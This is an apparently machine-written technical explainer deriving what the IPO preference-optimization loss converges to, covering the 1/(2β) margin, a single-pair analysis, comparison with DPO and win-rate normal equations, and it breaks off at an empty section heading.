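# What identity preference optimization (IPO) converges to when it regresses on binary preference labels

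## What is IPO trying to compute?

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. IPO then makes the kind of response raters pick more probable, while keeping the model close to the one it started from. Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) as a correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), published a year earlier.

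IPO's training step is a squared-error regression that takes only a few lines of code. Working out which distribution over responses the regression leads to is harder, and has to start from the distribution IPO was designed to produce.

### Policies, raters and win rates

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y, and this distribution is the policy. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training, usually one already fine-tuned on good example answers. The analysis applies to each prompt separately, so the notation omits the prompt.

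Two quantities describe what training has done. The log-ratio

s(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of y. A value of 0.69 means that y has become twice as likely. The log-ratio difference

h(y,y') = s(y) − s(y')

measures how far the model has moved towards y relative to y'. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so h is zero for every pair.

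The human preference probability P(y≻y') is the chance that a rater picks y over y'. Azar and colleagues attribute the randomness to which human is asked, so P = 0.7 means that seven in ten raters would choose y, though each of the ten may be certain of their choice. P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) sum to one, and P(y≻y) is 1/2. Nothing else constrains these numbers, so preferences can form a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that practitioners don't observe P directly, only noisy binary outcomes whose average is P.

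The responses that raters compare have to come from somewhere, and μ denotes the distribution that supplies them. It may be the reference policy, another model or a mixture. The win rate of y against μ is the chance that y beats a response drawn from μ:

P(y≻μ) = Σ μ(y')·P(y≻y'), summing over all y'.

An example from Azar and colleagues has four responses, A, B, C and D. A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with 0.75, and C beats A with 0.75, so the preferences among these three form a cycle. D beats each of the others with probability 0.75. If μ is uniform over the four, the win rates are 0.6875 for D, 0.4975 for A, 0.4375 for C and 0.3775 for B. Win rates can rank the responses despite the cycle because each is an average over μ.

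### The objective and its optimum

IPO's stated objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[P(y≻μ)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The first term is the trained model's overall win rate against μ. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is just the average log-ratio under the trained policy, Σ π(y)·s(y). It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price: at β = 0.1, one extra unit of divergence has to buy ten percentage points of win rate to be worth having. (Azar and colleagues write τ for β. Chen and colleagues use the letter β for its inverse, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

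The maximum has a closed form. Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻μ)/β)) ].

The expression π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻μ)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(P(y≻μ)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is a tilted distribution, meaning the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of a score. Here the score is the win rate, so we can call π* the win-rate tilt.

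For the four responses, with a uniform reference policy, the tilt comes out as follows.

| Response | Win rate against μ | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4975 | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| B | 0.3775 | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| C | 0.4375 | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| D | 0.6875 | 29.9% | 78.3% |

In log form, the optimum is s*(y) = P(y≻μ)/β − log Z. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) derives the same result from the gradient of the loss, which is zero when each response's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) equals the reference logit plus the win rate over β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no two values of s* can differ by more than 1/β. At β = 1, training to the optimum can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of about 2.7, however lopsided the preferences are.

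### Why differences are enough

The formula for π* can't be computed directly, because Z is a sum over every response the model could give, and there are far too many possible texts of a few hundred words to add up. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating the corresponding sum in their setting takes a lot of computation. The usual way to avoid computing Z is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses during training, a scoring model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to favor responses with high grades. But this requires a trained model of the win rate and constant sampling, and Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both.

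Their way out, which they took over from DPO, is to compare two responses. Each s*(y) contains the same −log Z, so subtraction removes it:

h*(y,y') = [P(y≻μ) − P(y'≻μ)] / β.

The subtraction loses no information, because h for all pairs determines s up to a constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the constant. Finding π* therefore means finding a policy whose log-ratio differences satisfy this equation on every pair. h is easy to compute, because a language model assigns a log-probability to any given text, and fitting h to given values is an ordinary regression.

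There is still a gap, since the right-hand side holds win rates and the data hold only picks. IPO closes it by minimising, over the recorded comparisons, the average of

( h(winner, loser) − 1/(2β) )².

Reading a labelled pair in both orders gives two targets, 1/β and 0, and the margin 1/(2β) is their midpoint. Azar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, π* is the only minimiser of this loss if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ and μ covers the same responses as π_ref.

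### Bradley-Terry, the reward tilt and DPO

IPO was a reaction to methods that rest on the Bradley-Terry model. This model assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(y), and that

P(y≻y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example: if raters prefer the first of three responses to the second with probability 0.6, and the second to the third with 0.7, then they must prefer the first to the third with about 0.778. No other value will do. The circle among A, B and C breaks the model outright, since no set of rewards can reproduce it.

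Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback fits such a reward to the comparisons, then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The same algebra, with r(y) in place of the win rate, gives the optimum π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the reward tilt. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents IPO as this same penalised objective with a different reward.

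DPO reaches the reward tilt without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to show that r(y) − r(y') equals β·h(y,y') at the optimum, where Z cancels again. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives a logistic loss on the policy, −log σ(β·h(winner, loser)), averaged over the recorded pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the minimiser is the reward tilt. Azar and colleagues saw a problem with unanimous labels. When P(y≻y') = 1, the reward difference has to be infinite, and the optimal policy gives y' zero probability whatever β is. Small samples are often unanimous. Even if the true preference is 0.8, three labels all agree on the favourite about half the time. Under IPO's objective, a unanimous preference between two responses, with uniform μ and π_ref, yields win rates of 3/4 and 1/4, and the favourite receives probability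 σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1.

So "the intended distribution" is ambiguous. It can mean the win-rate tilt, which maximizes IPO's objective, or the reward tilt, which someone who thinks in terms of rewards probably has in mind. The two can differ widely. For example, suppose there are two responses, one preferred to the other with probability 0.99, and that μ and π_ref are uniform and β = 1. The preferred response then has probability 99% under the reward tilt but only 62% under the win-rate tilt.

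Azar and colleagues treat both as cases of one general objective, in which a function transforms P before the averaging over μ. Leaving P unchanged gives IPO, and taking its log-odds gives the reward tilt whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data by themselves support only one kind of evaluation, a win rate against some chosen opponent, with any increasing function of P allowed inside the average. Their argument supports win rates in this broad sense but leaves open which function to use. In their experiments, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on two preference datasets, using the plain probability, its logarithm or its log-odds, and none of the three came out ahead across settings. Optimisation success predicted the final win rate better than the choice of function did.

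### Squared loss and a biased coin

How can a regression on picks recover anything about probabilities? Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and score heads as 1 and tails as 0. Someone has to name a number m in advance and pays the squared distance between m and the outcome. The expected payment is

0.7·(1 − m)² + 0.3·m² = (m − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The best choice is m = 0.7, the mean of the outcomes, even though each flip gives only 0 or 1. The remaining expected loss of 0.21 is the variance of the outcomes, which no choice of m can reduce. The mean is the best choice here because the loss is squared. If the loss were the absolute distance instead, the best choice would be m = 1 for any coin that gives 1 more often than 0, regardless of how biased it is.

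Shalizi (2024) proves in *Regression*, a set of lecture notes, that expected squared error equals the variance plus the squared distance from the guess to the mean. The same holds for each input separately. If there are many coins, each with a visible mark, the best prediction for each mark is the mean of that coin, called the conditional mean. In IPO, a pair of responses corresponds to the marked coin, the rater's pick is the flip, and h is the prediction. The analogy is imperfect because predictions for different coins can vary freely, whereas h is a difference of log-ratios, so h(A,C) must equal h(A,B) + h(B,C). This constraint has no effect when there are only two responses, but with more, a policy may be unable to match the mean of every pair at once.

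All of this concerns expected loss. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) write IPO's loss both as an average over N recorded comparisons and as an expectation over the distribution of pairs and raters. The policy that minimises the expectation is the population fixed point. The policy that minimises the average is different because it depends on the labels that were recorded, just as the estimated chance of heads is 0.8 after eight heads in ten flips but can only be 0 or 1 after a single flip. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note that some public datasets have two responses and one label per prompt, and warn that results about the population need not carry over.

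### One target for every pair

The usual descriptions of IPO make it hard to see how it could produce graded preferences. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, writes that IPO sets "a single, uniform target margin" for every pair in the dataset. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a constant margin over the reference model's log-ratio, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1/(2β) as the optimal margin. These descriptions are correct for the loss on one recorded comparison. The winner's log-ratio should exceed the loser's by 1/(2β) whether 51% or 99% of raters would have agreed with the pick, because neither the record nor the loss contains that percentage.

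At the optimum of the objective, by contrast, h varies between pairs. With two responses and a uniform μ, a 70–30 preference gives h = 0.2/β, and a 51–49 preference gives h = 0.01/β. Only a unanimous preference gives the full 0.5/β. In the example with four responses, raters prefer D to A and D to B 75% of the time in each case, but the optimal differences are 0.19/β and 0.31/β because A and B fare differently against the other responses. If IPO converges to the win-rate tilt, a regression with the same target for every recorded pair must end up at a different value for almost every one of them.

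## Why is the margin 1/(2β), and where does a single pair settle?

The margin 1/(2β) follows from the algebra, because the two responses in a comparison have no natural order. It is not a tuning choice about how far apart the winner and loser should end up.

### From a 0/1 label to the margin

Azar and colleagues start from a loss that mentions neither a winner nor a loser. Two responses y and y' arrive in some order, and the label I is 1 if the rater picks y and 0 if the rater picks y'. The loss is

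( h(y,y') − I/β )².

Dividing the label by β puts it on the same scale as h, because at the optimum of the objective a difference of 1 in win rate corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 1/β.

Now take one recorded comparison and write h for h(winner, loser). Read as (winner, loser), the pair has the label 1 and the loss is (h − 1/β)². Read as (loser, winner), it has the label 0, and because h(loser, winner) = −h, the loss is h². Both readings describe the same event, so Azar and colleagues enter both and average them:

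½·[ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = h² − h/β + 1/(2β²) = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²).

The last term does not involve the policy, so it has no effect on training. The remaining terms are the usual IPO loss, with a margin of 1/(2β), halfway between 1/β and 0.

Using each pair in one random order gives the same loss on average as using both orders, but with much more noise. At the start of training h is 0, so the slope of the loss in h is −2/β if the winner comes first and 0 if the loser does. The slope therefore has mean −1/β and standard deviation 1/β, so the random order alone adds as much noise as there is signal. Azar and colleagues give this reduction in variance as a reason for using both orders. Datasets usually store the winner first, and a program that used only that order would regress every comparison to 1/β instead of 1/(2β), as though β were half its nominal value.

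Moving both labels down by a half gives a tidier version. Let ℓ be +1 if the rater picks y and −1 if the rater picks y'. The loss on a comparison, in whichever order the responses come, is then

( h(y,y') − ℓ/(2β) )².

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses signed labels of this kind to treat preference learning as binary classification. A model outputs a number, which is correct if its sign matches ℓ, and the loss is a function of their product. For IPO the loss is (product − 1)². Since ℓ² = 1, this equals (number − ℓ)², so requiring a fixed margin for the winner is equivalent to regressing on the label.

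### One pair and many raters

Suppose that a share p of the labels on a pair favour y over y'. With h = h(y,y'), the expected loss is

p·( h − 1/(2β) )² + (1 − p)·( h + 1/(2β) )².

Expanding gives h² − 2h·(p − ½)/β + 1/(4β²), and completing the square gives

( h − (p − ½)/β )² + p(1 − p)/β².

The loss is smallest at h = (p − ½)/β, the mean of the noisy target, and the loss remaining there is the target's variance. The policy therefore reaches the full margin 1/(2β) only when p = 1.

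Each label can be thought of as pulling h towards a target, with a force proportional to the distance. If β = 0.1, labels for y pull h towards +5 and labels for y' pull it towards −5. If a label favors y with probability p = 0.75, h settles at 2.5. There the upward pull has strength 2.5 and the downward pull has strength 7.5, but the upward pull comes three times as often, so the two cancel on average.

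The table shows where a pair settles at β = 0.1. h is measured in nats (natural-log units), and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The probabilities hold when y and y' are the only responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

| Share p preferring y | h (nats) | Factor by which the odds of y grow | Probability of y | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
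| 1 | 5 | 148 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 55 | 0.982 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.924 | 18.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

Each additional percentage point of agreement adds the same amount to h, 0.01/β nats, but the final probability is far from linear in p. At this β, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 73–27 split in the model's output, and by p = 0.75 the output probability has covered most of the remaining distance to certainty.

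The last column helps in interpreting a training curve. Before training, h is 0 and the expected loss is 1/(4β²), here 25, for every pair. Perfect training lowers the loss only to 24 on a pair with p = 0.6, so a run on contentious comparisons can converge completely while the reported loss falls by just 4%.

With enough labels, IPO shrinks the reward difference of every pair, and it shrinks pairs with large differences the most. If a pair's true reward difference is r under the Bradley-Terry model, β·h settles at σ(r) − ½, which never exceeds r/4 for positive r. For example, when r is 0.2, about 55% of raters prefer the better response, so β·h settles at 0.05, a quarter of the true difference. A uniform target of ½ would be two and a half times the true difference. The usual description of IPO, which Rho infers from the uniform target, is that it amplifies the learning signal on hard pairs,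 whose true reward difference is below ½, and dampens it on easy ones. This is right for a pair with a single label but wrong for the expected loss.

Here p is the share in the data, which may differ from the share among raters. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated preference. If the published label is the majority's pick, a pair that raters split 60–40 enters the regression with p = 1. At β = 0.1, its margin then settles at 5 nats, whereas the raters' split would give 1 nat.

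If the share is known, one can put it into the loss directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a variant called conservative IPO, which replaces the margin with (2p̂ − 1)/(2β), where p̂ is an estimate of the share, for example from several raters' votes. This is the expected-label target written differently. By the decomposition above, its loss differs from that of ordinary IPO on binary labels with the same share only by the constant p(1 − p)/β², so the two have the same optimum, but conservative IPO avoids the label noise during training. The paper's own proposal, geometric IPO, does change the optimum. It multiplies the loss by (2p̂ − 1)² and leaves the target at 1/(2β). A weight can't move the minimum of a single squared term, so an isolated 60–40 pair goes to the full margin, only more slowly.

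### Why μ drops out when there are only two responses

The derivation so far took the pair as given and never used μ, but the intended optimum depends on win rates against μ. With only two responses, both approaches give the same result.

Let μ give y with probability m and y' with probability 1 − m, where 0 < m < 1. Two independent draws from μ are the same response with probability m² + (1 − m)², and these draws add only a constant to the loss because h(y,y) = 0 for every policy. The two draws differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which multiplies the expected loss derived above. This factor changes the pair's weight in the loss but doesn't move the pair's minimum.

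The win rates lead to the same place. They are

P(y≻μ) = m/2 + (1 − m)·p and P(y'≻μ) = m·(1 − p) + (1 − m)/2,

and when you subtract, every term containing m cancels and p − ½ remains. In the unanimous example from Azar and colleagues, a uniform μ gave win rates of 3/4 and 1/4. If μ supplied the favourite nine times in ten, they would be 0.55 and 0.05, but the difference would still be ½ and the favourite would still end with probability σ(1/(2β)).

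Even here the agreement depends on using each pair in both orders. Azar and colleagues warn that the conditional mean of the 0/1 target for a given ordered pair differs from the quantity in the objective. With two responses that mean is p/β, which is too high by 1/(2β), and averaging over the two orders removes the excess. With three or more responses, averaging no longer makes each pair's target equal to its win-rate difference, which also depends on the other responses.

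### From log-ratios to probabilities

The target for h sets the change in the log-odds of y against y', so the final odds depend on where the model started. They equal the reference odds multiplied by exp(h). If the reference policy makes y' ten times as likely as y, a 60–40 preference for y at β = 0.1 reduces those odds to about 3.7 to 1, and the trained model still produces the less popular response more often. A unanimous preference at the same β can overturn reference odds of up to 148 to 1. But these are probabilities of whole texts, and differences in length can produce much larger odds. If each token (a word or piece of a word) lowers the log-probability by about one nat, a response twenty tokens longer than the other starts about twenty nats lower, and a margin of 5 is too small to make up the difference.

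*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* calculates a similar limit for DPO, namely how often a perfectly trained model would give the preferred response the higher probability on the AlpacaFarm validation data. For Google's Gemma 7B, using whole-response probabilities, the limit ranged from 67% to 100% depending on β, with a median of 93%. The real model did so 40% of the time. The reference policy explains some of the failures, but at the median β most of the shortfall has another cause.

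When other responses exist, h also doesn't determine the probabilities of y and y', because it fixes only their ratio. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one constraint on two unknowns. Suppose the reference policy gives y 2% and y' 1%, and that h should be 1. The final ratio has to be about 5.4. A policy that gives them 5.4% and 1% satisfies this, and so does one that gives them 0.54% and 0.1%, even though the second makes the preferred response almost four times rarer than it was under the reference policy. The paper gives this freedom as the reason that methods of this family often lower the probability of the winner as well as the loser. If y and y' are the only responses, their probabilities sum to one, so the ratio determines both.

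### DPO on the same pair

DPO's expected loss on the pair is

−p·log σ(β·h) − (1 − p)·log σ(−β·h).

Its slope in h is −β·(p − σ(β·h)), which is zero when σ(β·h) = p. So DPO settles at

h = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ).

At DPO's optimum, the odds between the two responses are the reference odds times (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* from the preference frequencies in the data, without a learned reward model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* has the same formula under the Bradley-Terry assumption. For an isolated pair, this assumption holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1, since each such p is σ of some reward difference.

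Both methods favor the response most raters prefer, but they differ in how much extra agreement raises the target. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 2.3/β to DPO's target, as much as going from 50% to 91%, but only 0.009/β to IPO's. At p = 1, DPO's target is infinite. Training approaches it slowly because the slope of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as β·h grows, so the final policy on a unanimous pair depends heavily on when training stops. IPO's loss is lowest at the margin, so training pushes h back if it overshoots.

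Two results suggest that the squared loss isn't the main reason for this. Kim and colleagues construct a family of losses that share DPO's optimum, and one of them is a least-squares loss. It fits the odds p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit, so its target is infinite at p = 1, as it is for DPO. Asadi and colleagues argue that IPO stays close to the reference policy only because it uses soft labels. In their account, IPO treats every recorded winner as better with probability σ(½), about 62%, and they say the logistic loss with soft labels would protect against the same problem. Conservative DPO uses such labels, treating every recorded label as wrong with a fixed probability ε.

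The claim is easy to check for one pair. Conservative DPO behaves like DPO with p replaced by ½ + (1 − 2ε)·(p − ½). Setting ε to 1 − σ(½), about 0.378, makes it agree with IPO at p = 1, and this choice determines its values at every other p. All entries in the table are optimal values of h in nats.

| p | IPO, β = 0.1 | Conservative DPO, β = 0.1, ε = 0.378 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
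| 1 | 5 | 5 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 4.90 | 45.95 | 11.49 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.97 | 21.97 | 5.49 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.46 | 10.99 | 2.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third columns differ by at most 2%, so for a single pair, a logistic loss with heavily softened labels has nearly the same optimum as IPO. This comparison doesn't cover how quickly either method reaches its optimum.

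### The factor of four

The last column of the table uses a DPO coefficient four times as large as IPO's, and for p = 0.6 the two methods almost coincide. The reason is the slope of the logit. Its derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 at p = ½ and is larger everywhere else. Near an even split, therefore,

logit(p)/β ≈ 4·(p − ½)/β,

and this equals IPO's target if DPO's β is four times IPO's. Away from an even split DPO always goes further. With the coefficients matched in this way, its target exceeds IPO's by 1% at p = 0.6, 10% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9.

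With two responses and a uniform reference, DPO at β = 1 gives each response a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it, so a response that 60% of them prefer gets probability 60%. IPO at β = ¼ comes close to this, giving 59.9% when 60% of raters agree and 73.1% when 75% do, but it gives only 88.1% when they are unanimous.

One can reach the same factor from the losses themselves. Tang and colleagues expand a general loss f(β·h) to second order around h = 0, where the policy still equals the reference. The result is a squared loss, whatever smooth f one started from, and the ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)| determines its margin. For the logistic loss, f'(0) = −½ and f''(0) = ¼, and the expansion for a recorded winner is

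log 2 − β·h/2 + β²·h²/8 = (β²/8)·( h − 2/β )² + constant.

Close to the reference policy, DPO acts like IPO with a margin of 2/β, four times IPO's own margin of 1/(2β) at the same β. The expansion behind this comparison is accurate only while β·h is small, and at h = 2/β it equals 2. The expansion still works for a near-even pair, because opposing labels keep the optimum close to zero. For a lopsided pair it is inaccurate, and the true DPO optimum lies further from zero than the expansion predicts.

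Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models on labels generated by an 11-billion-parameter preference model and varied β for each loss. The squared loss did best at a coefficient of about 1, and most of the others, including DPO's logistic loss, did best at about 10. Both figures are rough, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts and much larger than the predicted ratio of 2 in their notation. The same paper also reports that the logistic loss did best overall at around 1, and in a separate comparison judged by Google's PaLM 2 model, every loss peaked somewhere between 0.1 and 1. These results are only weak evidence that IPO needs a smaller coefficient than DPO, and they don't confirm a factor of four. This may be because the theory compares optima on near-even pairs, while the experiments compare win rates of models at various stages of training.

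The factor still matters for anyone who switches methods without changing β. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the widely used TRL library offers IPO as an option of its DPO trainer, and β defaults to 0.1 for both. Under the formulas above, switching from DPO to IPO at that default cuts every target to a quarter or less. Setting β to 0.025 raises the IPO margin from 5 to 20 and keeps near-even pairs where DPO would have put them.

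### The same regression in other notations

A β copied from one paper into another paper's formula can be off by a factor of two or, in one case, inverted. The table shows how several papers write the loss on one recorded comparison, where h is the same log-ratio difference in every row.

| Source | Loss as written | Its coefficient in terms of β | Value that gives a margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
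| Azar and colleagues | τ·(h − 1/(2τ))² | τ = β | 0.1 |
| Asadi and colleagues | (β·h − ½)² | β | 0.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | (β·h − 1)² | 2β | 0.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | (h − β/2)² | 1/β | 10 |

In Tang and colleagues' expansion, DPO with coefficient b corresponds to a squared loss with coefficient b/2. In their notation, this coefficient is twice IPO's β, which is easy to miss. So b/2 = 2β and b = 4β, in agreement with the logit.

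*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines h with β already multiplied in but keeps 1/(2β) as the target. Taken literally, this puts the log-ratio difference at 1/(2β²), which is 50 nats at β = 0.1. This is presumably a slip, and the intended difference is the usual 1/(2β).

Constant factors in front of the square, such as Azar and colleagues' τ, change the size of the gradient but not the optimum. At β = 0.1, the gradient of (β·h − ½)² is a hundred times smaller than that of (h − 1/(2β))², so with plain gradient descent the learning rate would have to be a hundred times larger to compensate. If the IPO loss is added to other losses, the factor also affects its weight relative to them.

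The current version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* identifies its beta with Azar and colleagues' τ, but an older version calls beta the reciprocal of the gap between the log-ratios, which would make the gap 1/β instead of 1/(2β). More importantly, the older version says that the IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the tokens of a response, whereas DPO's loss sums them. The derivation above uses the sum. If the code averages, a β of 0.1 gives a margin of 5 nats per token. When both responses have 200 tokens, that amounts to 1,000 nats over the whole text, so the effective β is 0.0005. When the responses differ in length, no single conversion exists because each log-ratio has a different divisor.

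## What does the regression converge to when there are many responses?

With two responses, the policy can match the expected-label target exactly, because there is only one difference to fit. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, each with its own target, but a policy over them has only 99 numbers to adjust. The regression has to balance errors across the pairs, and the policy IPO converges to depends on that balance.

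### Targets that don't add up

Because h is a difference of scores, h(A,B) + h(B,C) must equal h(A,C). Expected-label targets often don't satisfy this equation. In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, and with β = 0.1, the target for h(A,B) is 4.9 nats, since 99% of raters prefer A to B, and the target for h(B,C) is 2.5. A policy that met both targets would have h(A,C) = 7.4, but the target for h(A,C) is −2.5, since 75% of raters prefer C to A.

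The conflict can arise without a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences of 0.6 and 0.7 along a chain imply a preference of 0.778 from end to end. At β = 0.1, the three targets are 1, 2 and 2.78, but the first two add up to 3. Reward differences add up along the chain, but IPO regresses on probabilities, which flatten out as the reward difference grows.

So the policy can't in general converge to a pair's expected-label target. For A against B, that target is 0.49/β, whereas the value that optimizes IPO's objective is 0.12/β.

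### Balancing each response's comparisons

Under independent sampling, the ordered pair (y,y') turns up with probability μ(y)·μ(y'). The expected loss on a pair is the squared distance from h to the expected-label target, plus label noise that no policy can affect. Averaged over pairs, this gives

L(s) = Σ μ(y)·μ(y')·( s(y) − s(y') − (P(y≻y') − ½)/β )² + constant.

Treat the scores s(y) as free numbers, since the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels out of every difference.

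At the minimum, the slope of L in each s(y) is zero. Dividing that slope by 4μ(y) leaves

Σ μ(y')·[ s(y) − s(y') − (P(y≻y') − ½)/β ] = 0, summing over all y'.

The bracket is the amount by which the policy misses the target on one pair. There is one such equation for each response, and together they are the normal equations of the regression. The equation for y requires the misses on its comparisons to average to zero over its opponents, though individual misses can still be large.

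Since μ sums to one, the equation simplifies to

s(y) − E_μ[s] = (P(y≻μ) − ½)/β.

Subtracting the same equation for y' removes E_μ[s] and the ½, which gives

h(y,y') = [P(y≻μ) − P(y'≻μ)]/β.

These are the log-ratio differences of the win-rate tilt, so under independent sampling the regression converges to the optimum of IPO's stated objective. Chen and colleagues reach the same result with matrices. Independent draws reduce the matrix of the normal equations to Diag(μ) − μμᵀ, which makes the equations simple enough to solve by hand.

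The derivation works because every response is paired with the same mix of responses, so only the average of its own targets matters. If the pairs were chosen another way, such as by taking the best and worst of several candidates, the weights wouldn't factor into μ(y)·μ(y') and the regression could converge to something different.

The term E_μ[s] explains why a response with a nearly average win rate can lose probability. Hu and colleagues write IPO's implied reward with the reference policy as the opponent, so μ = π_ref. In that case E_μ[s] equals −KL(π_ref‖π), where the divergence has its arguments in the reverse of the usual order, and a response gains probability only if its win rate exceeds ½ + β·KL(π_ref‖π). With the four responses, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, this divergence is 0.73 and the threshold is about 57%. A wins only 49.75% of its comparisons, so its probability falls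 from 25% to 11.7%.

### Why labels can stand in for win rates

Azar and colleagues prove the result in the other direction. They begin with a loss that has the win-rate difference as its target, so that π* obviously minimises it. Their Proposition 3 then shows that replacing this target with the raw label changes the loss only by a constant. Write w(y) for P(y≻μ) and I for the 0/1 label. The two losses are

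E[( h(y,y') − (w(y) − w(y'))/β )²] and E[( h(y,y') − I/β )²].

When you expand the squares, h² appears in both, and the squared targets don't involve the policy. Only the cross-terms can differ, so it is enough to show that

E[h·I] = E[h·(w(y) − w(y'))].

On the left, h splits into s(y) − s(y'), which gives E[s(y)·I] − E[s(y')·I]. For the first of these, hold y fixed. Because the draws are independent, the opponent still has distribution μ whatever y is, so I averages to w(y). For the second, hold y' fixed. Now I averages to the chance that a draw from μ beats y', which is 1 − w(y') because P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) sum to one. Both draws have the same distribution, so the two terms combine into

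E[s·w] − E[s·(1 − w)] = E[s·(2w − 1)].

The right side has four products. Two multiply a response's score by its own win rate, and each contributes E[s·w]. The other two multiply one response's score by the other's win rate, and by independence each contributes −E[s]·E[w]. The average win rate E[w] is ½, since two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The total is 2E[s·w] − E[s], which equals the left side.

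The proof uses three facts:

- h is a difference of scores.
- The two responses are independent draws from one distribution.
- The two preference probabilities for a pair sum to one.

The first is the same additivity that made the pairwise targets impossible to meet. Without it, the result would fail. A model that could assign any value to each pair, with no underlying scores, would converge to the expected-label target on every pair, and win rates would not appear in the solution.

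Since the win-rate loss is the mean squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity, one can also write IPO's expected loss as

2·Var_μ( s(y) − P(y≻μ)/β ) + constant.

The variance is zero exactly when s(y) and P(y≻μ)/β differ by the same amount for every response μ can produce.

### Uniqueness, and responses nobody compares

Azar and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that when μ and π_ref cover the same responses, π* is unique and the loss has no other local minimum among policies with that coverage. They write the policy in terms of logits, which makes the loss a convex quadratic. Its only flat direction is adding the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the policy.

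The theorem applies to a policy with a separate logit for each response. In a neural network, each parameter affects the probabilities of many responses, and the theorem doesn't rule out local minima in the network's parameters.

The condition on coverage is necessary. In the paper's counterexample, π_ref is uniform over three responses but μ produces only the first two. The loss then determines only the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first to the second and β = 0.25, so the ratio has to be 2.72. Probabilities of 50%, 18.4% and 31.6% minimise the loss, and so do 5%, 1.8% and 93.2%. The win-rate tilt assigns the third response a definite probability, but that probability depends on how often the third response would beat the others, and the data include no such comparisons.

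The result of training then depends on the initial policy. With one logit per response, gradient descent from π_ref would raise the first logit by 0.5, lower the second by 0.5 and leave the third unchanged, giving probabilities of 50.6%, 18.6% and 30.7%. The win-rate tilt gives the same probabilities if the third response wins exactly half its comparisons, so the procedure in effect treats an unseen response as average.

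The theorem holds even for responses that μ rarely produces, but these responses have little influence on the loss. If μ(y) is 0.001, an error of one nat in s(y) adds about 0.002 to the expected loss, which is 25 at the start of training when β = 0.1.

### Keeping the scores and dropping the cycles

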